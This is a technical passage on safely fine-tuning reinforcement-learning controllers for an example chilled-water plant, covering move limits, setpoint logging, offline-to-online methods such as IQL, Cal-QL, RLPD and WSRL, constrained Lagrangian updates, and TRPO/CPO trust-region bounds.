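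Other penalties act on how the moves themselves change. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties on the size of each move, on the difference between successive moves, and on the change in that difference, which they call jerk. In a simulated two-zone building, the jerk penalty cut equipment switching by 60%. On two simulated walking and hopping robots, it lowered the average reward by about 30%, a reduction they describe as modest. They measured smoothness by jerk, which favours the jerk penalty.

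A jerk penalty is a poor substitute for a move limit on a slow plant. The penalty is zero during a steady climb, so a policy could raise the water temperature by 1 °C at every decision and be penalized only when the climb starts and stops.

Blending each request with earlier commands also smooths control, but it doesn't cap the size of a change. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) deals with slug flow, in which gas and liquid move through a pipe in alternating plugs and abrupt valve movements can make the pressure swings worse. Its controller gives 80% weight to the new command and 20% to the previous one. The root-mean-square change in the control signal was 0.021. The paper attributes this to a penalty on rapid changes, but the blending was also active, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. In the example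 plant, the same blending would turn a requested jump of 2.0 °C into an immediate move of 1.6 °C, more than six times the limit.

### Requested and applied setpoints

Clipping and blending both make the setpoint that the plant applies differ from the one that the policy outputs. A controller that learns from its own records has to account for this difference.

Suppose the water is at 6.0 °C, the policy requests 8.0 °C and the move limit reduces this to 6.25 °C. Power falls by 2.5 kW and the hottest room warms by 0.125 °C. If the log records the requested 8.0 °C rather than the applied 6.25 °C, the critic learns that 8.0 °C has these small effects, when it would actually save 20 kW and warm the room by 1.0 °C. The error does little harm while the limit is in place, but if engineers later relax the limit, the critic will rate a jump to 8.0 °C as harmless.

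Logging the requested setpoint is defensible if the learning algorithm treats the limit as part of the plant. The critic then learns the result of requesting 8.0 °C, even when the limit causes a different setpoint to be applied. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare this with making the limit the last stage of the policy, so that training accounts for its effect directly. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way.

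Both arrangements suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. From 6.0 °C, requests for 6.5, 7.0 and 9.0 °C all produce 6.25 °C and earn the same reward, so training on these data does not favor a moderate request over an extreme one. If the limit is part of the policy, a small change to an excessive request does not change the applied setpoint, so the training signal for that request vanishes. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage in this case, although suitable corrections could compensate for it.

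The usual correction is to penalise the gap between the requested and applied actions. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) used five learning algorithms on a simulated quadrotor drone to compare this penalty with three alternatives: logging the request without a penalty, logging the applied action, and learning from both the penalised request and the applied action. Penalising the request gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Logging the applied action helped when the safety layer chose the nearest permitted action, as a move limit does, but hurt when it substituted an unrelated safe action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend logging the applied action only for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

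Their drone learned from scratch in simulation, where the limits stayed the same. A plant's limits change as engineers gain confidence, but a record of what the equipment did stays valid. The safest practice is to log both the requested and applied setpoints, train an off-policy critic on the applied one, and penalize the policy for the gap between them. The penalty need not reduce savings, because the policy can move toward 8.0 °C in small steps, requesting 6.25 °C now and 6.5 °C at the next decision. The penalty should be proportional to the gap, because Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none.

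The state given to the critic must also include the previous applied setpoint. Without it, the critic cannot account for whether 7.0 °C is one small move away or four, or predict a move penalty, which depends on both the old and the new setpoint. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control* adds the previous command to the state for this reason, and Ahmed and colleagues add the last three. For the example plant, the state should include the last four setpoints, because their effects may not have reached the rooms yet. If a controller also switches equipment, the state should include the time since the last switch.

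The move limit should apply to training targets too. Otherwise, the maximum in the target can come from a setpoint that the limit rules out. Fewer candidates also mean less exaggeration. In the earlier example, it falls from about 15 kW with nine setpoints to about 8.5 kW if the limit leaves only three: the current setpoint and a quarter of a degree either side.

A learned controller may not receive a record of every change that other systems make to its commands, such as those made by the building management system in BCOOLER's case. The correction layer that Durkin and colleagues place after their offline-trained policy also changes actions, which would matter if the policy kept learning. The log should therefore record the applied setpoint as read from the equipment, after any changes by other systems.

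Smoothing can also make learning easier. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) applies a weighted average of recent actions, on the grounds that a drastic change can wipe out the effect of earlier actions before the controller has learned from them. In the example plant, if the setpoint jumped from 5.0 to 9.0 °C and back within the hour, no one could attribute the resulting room temperatures to either setting. The average must be logged as the applied action, or the critic will attribute each result to a setpoint that the plant never received.

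## Choosing a fine-tuning method

Move limits cap the harm from one bad setpoint, but they don't stop training from making the whole policy worse, which often happens soon after fine-tuning begins. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a policy offline for BallCircle, a simulated task with a safety limit. The policy's return, or total reward, was 166 before fine-tuning. It fell to 55 after 100 rounds of ordinary fine-tuning and recovered to 177 by the 500th. Each round consisted of three runs of the task and one change to the policy, so a plant that completed one run a day would need 300 days to reach the 100th round.

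### Why performance drops at first

Fine-tuning problems start with the critic, because offline algorithms that lower the value of unfamiliar actions can leave its values too low, and by more for some actions than for others.

Suppose the example plant's policy holds 7.0 °C on ordinary days, which saves 10 kW compared with 6.0 °C, while 6.5 °C would save 5 kW. For simplicity, an action's value here is its average saving. After offline training, the critic values 7.0 °C at 4 kW and 6.5 °C at 3.5 kW. It badly undervalues 7.0 °C but still ranks it above 6.5 °C, so the policy chooses the better setpoint. During online fine-tuning, each new result moves the critic's value halfway towards the measured saving.

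| Stage | Value of 7.0 °C (true: 10 kW) | Value of 6.5 °C (true: 5 kW) | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After offline training | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 °C |
| After one trial of 6.5 °C | 4.0 | 4.25 | 6.5 °C |
| After two more results at 6.5 °C | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 °C |
| After one trial of 7.0 °C | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 °C |

The new data are accurate, but they halve the saving because they correct the estimated value of 6.5 °C and leave the larger error at 7.0 °C in place. The policy switches to 6.5 °C, the worse setpoint, and collects no more results at 7.0 °C until exploration happens to try it again. If the first result had come from 7.0 °C, the estimate for that setpoint would have risen to 7 kW, and the estimate for 6.5 °C could never have overtaken it.

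Noise adds to the problem. The example plant's readings vary by 15 kW from day to day, so moving a value halfway towards a single day's reading shifts it at random by about 7.5 kW, more than the true difference between the two setpoints.

The critic may rank actions wrongly even before fine-tuning starts. Chen and colleagues compared the critic's ranking of situations and actions from the BallCircle records with the returns that the policy actually earned from them. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.39. A policy that follows such a critic can get worse before any new data arrive. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) attributes this kind of disagreement to approximation errors and gaps in the data. Before fine-tuning, its method adjusts the critic to agree with the policy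 by lowering the value of any action that the critic rates above the policy's own choice.

### Four remedies

The best-known remedies date from 2021 to 2024. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the oldest, never evaluates the critic at actions that are missing from the data. As *HOFLON* sets out, it trains a separate network $V(s)$ to estimate the value of a state, by minimising

$$|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

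over the recorded actions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $V$ is too high and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low therefore counts nine times as much as one that is too high. If half the records for a state show 7.0 °C with a saving of 10 kW and half show 6.5 °C with 5 kW, $V$ settles at 9.5 kW, close to the better action. The critic then trains on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains no maximum over untried actions. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$.

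This weighting makes the policy slow to follow small errors. After the trial of 6.5 °C in the example, the two values are 4.25 and 4.0 kW. With $\beta = 0.2$ per kW, a record at 6.5 °C gets only 5% more weight than one at 7.0 °C, so the policy hardly moves while most of the data are at 7.0 °C. The policy is also slow to adopt real improvements, because an action that is 5 kW better gets only 2.7 times the weight.

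Calibrated Q-learning, the subject of *Cal-QL* (2023), limits how far offline training can lower the critic's values. It builds on an older method, conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values for the policy's own actions and rewards high values for recorded ones. The calibrated version adds a floor:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

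Here $D$ is the recorded data, $\pi$ the policy, $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty, and $V_{\text{ref}}$ the return that a reference policy achieved, usually the policy that produced the data. Once a value falls below $V_{\text{ref}}$, lowering it further does not reduce the penalty.

In the example plant, the existing controller saves 0 kW by definition, so with a floor based on its records, the penalty could still lower the estimated saving at 7.0 °C to 4 kW. If engineers first ran the frozen policy and used its measured saving of 10 kW as the floor, the penalty could not lower the estimate that far, and 6.5 °C would not rank above 7.0 °C after a trial showed a saving of 5 kW there.

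RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data, 2023) draws half of each training batch from the offline data and half from new data (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025, *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*). It starts from random networks, which no plant owner would put in control, but equal sampling also works with a pretrained policy.

Equal sampling gives new data a lot of influence. Two years of records from the example plant contain about 70,000 decisions, and the first day of learning adds 96. These new decisions would make up 0.14% of the data in a single pool, but equal sampling makes them half of every batch. One unusual day could therefore dominate the training.

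WSRL, or Warm-Start RL (2024), discards the old records and keeps the pretrained networks. Before any further training, the unchanged policy collects new data. In the example, this warm-up supplies results at 7.0 °C before training can rank 6.5 °C above it. Li and colleagues used a warm-up of 5,000 steps in their tests, which would take 52 days on the example plant. Engineers who run the unchanged policy to establish a baseline collect these data anyway.

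### When to stay close to the policy or to the data

WSRL keeps the pretrained policy and discards the offline data, RLPD does the reverse, and neither is always better. Li and colleagues show WSRL far ahead on a simulated maze and RLPD far ahead on a simulated manipulation task. They explain the difference by comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the offline data. If the policy is clearly better (which they call the superior regime), fine-tuning should stay close to the policy. If the data are clearly better (the inferior regime), training should keep using the data. If the two are about equal (the comparable regime), either approach should work.

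The study covered 63 combinations of simulated task, data set and offline algorithm, with ten repetitions of each experiment. For each combination, it compared the best method that preserves the policy with the best method that reuses the data.

| Regime | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Reusing the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior: policy better than data | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
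| Inferior: policy worse than data | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 cases and wrong in three. It did worst in the comparable regime, but the choice mattered little there because the gap was small in six of the eight cases.

Li and colleagues also tracked how well the critic predicted the old data during fine-tuning. In an inferior-regime task, the squared error of a critic trained without those data rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its values diverged. In a superior-regime task, the error peaked near 100 and the values on the old data did not diverge. These step counts come from benchmarks, and the example plant would take almost three years to make 100,000 decisions.

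Engineers have to measure the frozen policy's return to find out which regime a plant is in. The critic's values are a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues used them to classify the cases, correct predictions fell from 71% to 51%, and predictions that pointed the wrong way rose from 5% to 30%. In the example plant, a 10 kW saving would indicate the superior regime, but it would take at least nine days of frozen operation to reach twice its standard error. BCOOLER's history also fits that regime, since its developers got better models after dropping the rule-based controller's records.

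Average return does not measure which actions the data cover, a factor Li and colleagues leave to future work. Old records may also be worth keeping for rare conditions, even when the policy is better on average.

The early drop may matter more to a plant owner than it does in a benchmark score. In the superior regime, warm-up beat continued use of the offline penalty in 27 of 32 cases, mostly because the penalty limited later improvement. But the penalty also kept the early loss smaller. It is the better choice if a week of poor control costs more than the plant would gain from several months of slightly higher savings. A trust region, which limits how far each update can move the policy, is another way to reduce the drop.

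### What goes wrong under constraints

A policy that must also respect a limit has more ways to fail. Chen and colleagues studied policies that have to keep an accumulated cost, such as the time that a room spends above its limit, below a threshold. Their method trains one critic $Q$ for the reward and another, $Q_c$, for the cost, and the policy maximises $Q - \lambda Q_c$. The factor $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round, the usual rule adjusts it by

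$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - C_{\text{limit}})\big)$$

where $C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ a learning rate. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

The cost critic usually starts out wrong, because most recorded actions were safe and had zero cost, while offline algorithms deliberately assign high costs to unfamiliar actions. In the BallCircle experiment, the fine-tuned policy's cost fell to 0, against a limit of 20, as its return dropped to 55. The example plant's records would have the same effect. They contain years of safe operation at 6.0 °C, so the cost critic would rate 7.0 °C as dangerous, although operating at 7.0 °C normally warms the hottest room only to 23.0 °C.

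Chen and colleagues correct both critics before fine-tuning starts. They leave the policy unchanged and retrain the critics on the offline data to predict that policy's results, without the penalties for unfamiliar actions. The target for the reward critic is

$$r + \gamma\big(Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_0(a'|s')\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the offline policy and $a'$ an action drawn from it. The logarithm raises the value of states in which the policy is undecided. The cost critic has a similar target. This step needs no contact with the plant. On BallCircle it raised the rank correlation for recorded situations from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost.

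For situations chosen at random, the correlations reached only 0.57 and 0.36, and on another task, CarRun, the reward correlation stayed near zero. Retraining on the same records cannot add information missing from them. Chen and colleagues also found that the corrected critics tended to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. They welcome this because it encourages exploration, but on a plant it is a reason to keep tight limits on the actions.

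The multiplier $\lambda$ can also be badly wrong. On BallCircle, one offline algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. At 1,500, a predicted cost of 0.1 cancels out 150 points of return, so the policy will hardly try anything. If $\lambda$ starts at zero instead, the policy ignores the limit until $\lambda$ has risen. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the cost exceeds the limit by 10 in every round, $\lambda$ takes seven rounds to reach 0.65. With one update a week, the rooms would be too warm for about seven weeks.

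*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) speeds this up by treating the multiplier as the output of a PID controller. The usual rule corresponds to the integral term alone. A proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation appears, and a derivative term raises it while the cost is still rising towards the limit. Chen and colleagues adapt the strength of these terms during fine-tuning, increasing the proportional and integral terms when the average cost is above the limit and reducing them when it is below.

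With corrected critics and the adaptive multiplier, the BallCircle policy reached a reward of 580 after 100 rounds, at a cost of 19.2. But the cost could spike early in fine-tuning, and in one of the eight settings in the main comparison it was still 60 after 100 rounds, three times the limit. A controller fine-tuned with a multiplier therefore still needs hard limits, as does one with a move penalty.

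### A test on a simulated bioreactor

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data*, Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona trained a policy offline with IQL, then fine-tuned it online with TD3 on a process model. The policy controlled the light and nitrate supply of a bioreactor that grows microalgae. The offline data consisted of 1,000 simulated runs with 20 decisions each. TD3 is a standard online algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Each training batch mixed old and new data, with the share of new data rising over time. The fine-tuned policy earned more than the offline policy and varied less between runs.

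All of this took place in simulation. The same model generated the "historical" data and served as the plant during fine-tuning and testing, so fine-tuning had no mismatch between model and plant to correct. The result shows that the policy could improve when its data and its plant followed the same equations, but it is weaker evidence about real plants than Gil and colleagues' short trial on their algae pond.

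Wang and colleagues also describe IQL differently from the version above, with a penalty on values over a fixed threshold. Engineers who want to reproduce the result should check which version their software uses.

### Leaving the networks fixed

A controller can avoid the early drop entirely by not training on the plant. *HOFLON* does this for start-ups and product changes, where each run has a clear end. Offline, its critic learns to predict the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action. The targets contain only recorded rewards, so the inflated maximum never enters the training. A second model, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct recorded combinations of state and action, and a large reconstruction error marks a combination as unfamiliar. In operation, both models stay fixed, and at every step the controller searches for the action that maximises

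$$Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ is the reconstruction error and $a_{\text{prev}}$ the previous action. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ here are fixed settings. BCOOLER searched for its actions in a similar way but retrained its model every day.

In 100 simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor, this controller earned an average reward of 13,044. An IQL policy earned 10,583, and the conventional controllers that had produced the data earned 10,135. The search took about a quarter of a second, and the controller acted every 30 minutes.

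Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, examined how much the autoencoder contributes. In a typical state, its penalty varied by at most 0.024 across all possible actions, while the critic's prediction varied by 247. Yet 4 of 15 simulated start-ups failed without the penalty, and none failed with it. The critic consists of decision trees, which give many neighbouring actions exactly the same value, so even a tiny penalty can determine which of them is chosen.

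Chan and colleagues replaced both models with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction $\mu$ an uncertainty $\sigma$. The controller maximises $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, minus the same penalty on large moves. With $\kappa = 0$, which ignores the uncertainty, 13 of 15 start-ups failed, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K instead of holding 350 K. Far from its data, the model predicts the average recorded return, so an untried action can look better than a familiar one whose predicted return is below average. With $\kappa = 3$, no start-up failed. The median reward was 13,464, close to the original design's 13,393, but the worst run improved from 12,411 to 13,398.

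They chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same three sequences of measurement noise on which they report the results, which could make that value look better than it is. The risk is small for their main model, because every value they tried from 0.5 to 3 avoided failure. A different Gaussian process was much more sensitive to $\kappa$. It predicted held-out records equally well, but 12 of 15 start-ups failed at $\kappa = 0.25$, and at $\kappa = 3$ the reactor settled 2.0 K above its target. Accuracy on old records is therefore a poor guide to how a critic will behave in control. All of these tests used one simulator with the same initial state, and none included changes in the plant itself.

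Fixed networks cannot learn from a persistent error such as the 2.0 K one. Chan and colleagues suggest retraining the critic when more data become available, which would turn the method into periodic fine-tuning. Bloor and colleagues describe a related algorithm for batch processes where data are expensive. It does learn, using a Gaussian-process critic, and it needed less data than a comparable neural network.

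### Training at every step or once a night

The learning methods above can train after every decision or once a night on the day's data. In the two-setpoint example, switching to nightly training can prevent the drop by itself. If the policy changes after every decision, one early trial of 6.5 °C is enough to switch it to that setpoint. With nightly training, the policy returns to 7.0 °C after each trial. If exploration uses 6.5 °C for 4 of the day's 96 decisions, the night's training data also includes 92 results at 7.0 °C. The estimated values of both setpoints end up close to their true values, and the policy stays at 7.0 °C. Results from the same day also share the same weather, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

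Dead time is another reason to train in nightly batches rather than at every step. When the example plant raises its water temperature, its power use falls an hour before the data show the hottest room warming. Training at every step would therefore reward the saving before its effect on comfort was known. A nightly batch can leave out the last hour's decisions until the next night.

Nightly training leaves a bad update in place for 96 decisions, and many training passes over one hot day can overfit the policy to that day. Mixing in data from earlier weeks reduces this overfitting. BCOOLER and the algae pond controller were both trained once a day, so their results don't show whether training at every step would have worked better or worse.

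For the example plant, it is sensible to run the 7.0 °C policy unchanged for the 52-day warm-up, retrain the critic on the resulting data and then begin nightly training. The warm-up data, like the old records from 6.0 °C, cover little more than one setpoint, so only deliberate exploration can show whether 7.5 °C is better.

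## Limiting how far each update changes the policy

Fine-tuning can do the most damage when a single update replaces a working policy with a very different one. The theory behind trust regions, which limit the size of this change, starts with *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which introduced an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. Instead of replacing the old policy $\pi$ with a newly trained policy $\pi'$, the algorithm mixes the two:

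$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a|s)$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the controller follows the new policy on a random 5% of its decisions and the old one on the rest.

### Why small changes protect improvement

Replacing the whole policy is risky even when the critic is nearly right. If the critic's estimate of the average reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, a policy that always takes the action the critic scores highest can be worse than the old one by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ kW, the loss can reach almost 20 kW, twice what the example plant's 7.0 °C policy saves.

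The old policy's data cover the states it visits. While the plant runs at 7.0 °C, its hottest room is normally at 23.0 °C, and the records can show the effect of a single decision to run at 8.5 °C from there. A policy that holds 8.5 °C warms that room to 23.75 °C, and the records contain little about what happens next. If a mixture gives the new policy a 5% chance of making each decision, there is an 81% chance that the old policy made all four decisions in the last hour, so most decisions still start from conditions that the records cover.

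Estimates from old data can therefore be accurate for the first departure from the old policy, but they become inaccurate when a second departure follows before the effects of the first have died away. The expected gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but the error grows with $\alpha^2$, so a small enough $\alpha$ gives an improvement whenever $\pi'$ is better on average in the old policy's states.

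For rewards between 0 and $R$, Kakade and Langford prove that letting the new policy make a share $\alpha = (1-\gamma)A/4R$ of the decisions raises the average reward by at least $A^2/8R$, where $A$ is the average benefit of letting it make one decision. The example plant's savings span 40 kW between 5.0 and 9.0 °C, so $R = 40$. Choosing 7.5 °C instead of 7.0 °C for one decision saves 5 kW for that decision only, which adds 0.05 kW to the discounted average. The share is then about 0.000003, or one decision every nine years. A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual size of the benefit instead of the worst case, which raises the share to about one decision in 240. The guaranteed improvement is then only 0.009 kW, while a full switch would save 5 kW.

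The algorithm also has to restart the system from chosen states to estimate $A$, which is possible in a simulator but not in an occupied building. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration yet keeps the guarantee at each step with function approximators such as neural networks.

### Measuring the difference between policies

To limit changes in policies that are not simple mixtures, engineers need a measure of the distance between two policies. Total variation adds up the differences between the probabilities that they give to each action, then halves the sum:

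$$D_{\text{TV}}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities as ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero for identical policies. If the old policy chooses 7.0 °C 90% of the time and 7.5 °C otherwise, and the new one chooses 7.0 °C 80% of the time, the total variation is 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.044 from the new policy to the old and 0.037 in the other direction, so a limit on KL divergence has to specify the order. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$.

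KL divergence is infinite when $p$ includes an action that $q$ never takes. It therefore can't be used to limit updates to a policy that outputs a single setpoint for each state, since changing that setpoint by even 0.01 °C would make the divergence infinite.

### What the bounds guarantee

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any two policies that choose their actions with some randomness. Their algorithm is known as TRPO, and their bound is

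$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ \ge\ L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi,\tilde\pi)$$

where $\eta(\tilde\pi)$ is the new policy's expected discounted return and $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ is an estimate of it that assumes the new policy visits the same states as the old policy $\pi$. $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. The advantage of an action is the change in return from taking it once and then going back to the old policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.

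At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. An update within a KL limit of $\delta$ can raise the estimate $L$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so we can compare this maximum with the penalty.

| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective look-ahead at 15 minutes per decision | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Largest gain at a KL limit of 0.01 | 1.4 ε | 14 ε |
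| Penalty at a KL limit of 0.01 | 3.6 ε | 396 ε |
| Largest KL limit that could guarantee any improvement | 0.0015 | 0.000013 |

A shorter look-ahead makes the bound less pessimistic but ignores slower effects. The bound does not guarantee an improvement in either column at 0.01, the limit that Schulman and colleagues used in their robot experiments. Such an update will not necessarily do harm, but the theorem cannot rule it out.

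Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds limits on accumulated costs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound the cost after an update by

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\pi_{k+1}$ is the policy after the update, $J_C$ its expected discounted cost, $d$ the permitted cost and $\delta$ the KL limit. $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy make one decision.

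In the example plant, suppose each decision with the hottest room above 24.0 °C has a cost of 1. A room that is always too warm then has a discounted cost of 100, and $d = 1$ permits breaches on about 1% of decisions. If $\varepsilon_C$ and the KL limit are both 0.01, the CPO bound is 15, or breaches on about 15% of decisions. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound of 2, because the discounted number of decisions is 100 and each can add at most 0.01, so the cost can rise by at most 1. The CPO bound is tighter only at KL limits below about 0.00005.

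These formulas break down as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is a problem for plants that run all year. *ACPO* (2023) instead derives worst-case bounds on performance loss and constraint violation for the long-run average.

### What the practical algorithms do

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in their theorem would make the steps very small. The algorithm they ran replaces it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over visited states rather than enforced in every state, and uses estimated advantages where the proof assumes exact ones. It learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation, whereas a version with a fixed penalty learned no hopping or walking gait that moved forward. They could test a limit on every state only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower than with the averaged limit.

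Averaging has some theoretical support. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) used Pinsker's inequality to derive a worst-case loss for TRPO's average limit, and the CPO bound also uses the average. But both results assume the algorithm solves its optimisation problem exactly. In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost near the old policy, then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. If the policy is already over the limit and no permitted step would bring it back, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety factor by penalising the policy for the predicted risk of soon entering an unsafe state.

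On simulated robots, CPO kept the constraint cost close to its limit throughout training, while a gradually learned Lagrange multiplier often over- or under-corrected. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight. On one task, a weight of 1 led to very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's trust region.

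TRPO and CPO estimate each step from data that the current policy has just collected. A nightly update in the example plant would have data from only 96 decisions, all made in one day's weather, so a step could pass the cost check because the day was cool.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose that the example plant's policy draws each setpoint from a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 °C. For two such policies with the same $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the KL divergence, which for a single setpoint is

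$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

An update can therefore move the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$. With a KL limit of 0.01, that is 0.1 × √0.02, or about 0.014 °C. The limit of 0.000013 from the table would allow only 0.0005 °C.

Because the limit applies to an average, an update can change the policy more in rare states. If it changes only the 1% of decisions made in the hottest conditions, the setpoint there can move by 0.14 °C while the average divergence stays at 0.01. That is ten times as far as it could move if the change were spread evenly across all decisions.

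Even steps of only 0.014 °C move the policy's mean by 1.4 °C after 100 updates in the same direction. With nightly updates, a policy that starts at 7.0 °C in January could reach 8.4 °C by mid-April. It would save another 14 kW, but the hottest room's margin would shrink from 1.0 to 0.3 °C just before summer. Every update would have passed its check, although the KL divergence between the first and last policies would be 100.

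A hundred random steps would typically move the mean by only 0.14 °C, so a drift of 1.4 °C points to a persistent cause. The cause may be a real improvement or a systematic error, such as rewarding the power saving before the rooms have warmed.

The limit on each update therefore needs a second limit, on the policy's total distance from a fixed reference policy that engineers have tested and approved. With a total limit of 0.5 °C, the policy could reach this limit after about 35 updates and could then move no farther from the reference. The reference should change only when engineers approve a new one, because if it followed each update automatically, the second limit would restrict only the size of each update, as the first already does.

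Engineers should set the total limit in degrees, because the KL divergence for a given shift depends on $\sigma$. A shift of 0.5 °C corresponds to a KL divergence of 12.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 °C and 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 °C.

### Ways to stay near a reference

| Method | Example | Does it cap the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on KL divergence | training trades distance from the reference against expected savings | No |
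| Check on recorded states | engineers reject a policy that differs from the reference by more than 0.5 °C in any recorded state | Only in those states |
| Band around the reference | the plant receives a setpoint within 0.5 °C of the reference's | Yes |
| Output blending | the plant receives 90% of the reference's setpoint plus 10% of the new one | Yes, while the new share is small |

A penalty lets the policy move further when the critic estimates a larger gain. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal penalised policy as the offline policy's probabilities multiplied by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. For the Gaussian policy, this shifts the mean by $\sigma^2 g/\beta$, where $g$ is the critic's estimate of the value of each extra degree. With $\beta = 1$ and the correct value of 10 kW per degree, the shift is 0.1 °C. If the critic wrongly estimates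 100 kW per degree, the shift is 1.0 °C, so the penalty gives less protection the more the critic overestimates the value.

The weight is also hard to choose because KL divergence and energy savings have different units. Chan and colleagues had the same difficulty with their penalty on unfamiliar actions. They avoided it with their Gaussian process, which expresses uncertainty in the same units as the return.

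Comparing policy outputs on recorded plant states works for any policy, including a deterministic one. Engineers can run the old and new policies on the states from all 70,000 decisions in two years of records. They can also check the hottest afternoons separately, since an average over all the records would hide differences there.

Checking a new policy on recorded states can miss drift, because those states include the old policy's recent setpoints rather than the new policy's. Consider a faulty policy that always requests 0.25 °C more than the previous setpoint. On records from steady operation at 7.0 °C, it requests 7.25 °C every time and passes a check that allows a difference of up to 0.5 °C from the old policy. On the plant, it keeps adding 0.25 °C to its own last setpoint and climbs to 9.0 °C. An average KL limit computed on the same records can miss this fault for the same reason.

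A band prevents this climb because it applies while the policy runs. At each decision, the reference policy computes its own setpoint, and the code clips the new policy's setpoint to within 0.5 °C of it. A move limit instead compares each setpoint with the previous one. The reference policy must not respond to the plant's previous setpoint, or the band will rise with that setpoint.

Some researchers keep the policy close to the pretrained one by freezing the pretrained network and learning a correction to its output. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* that this makes the pretrained policy less expressive. That matters much less for a controller that chooses one water temperature than for a robot arm with many joints.

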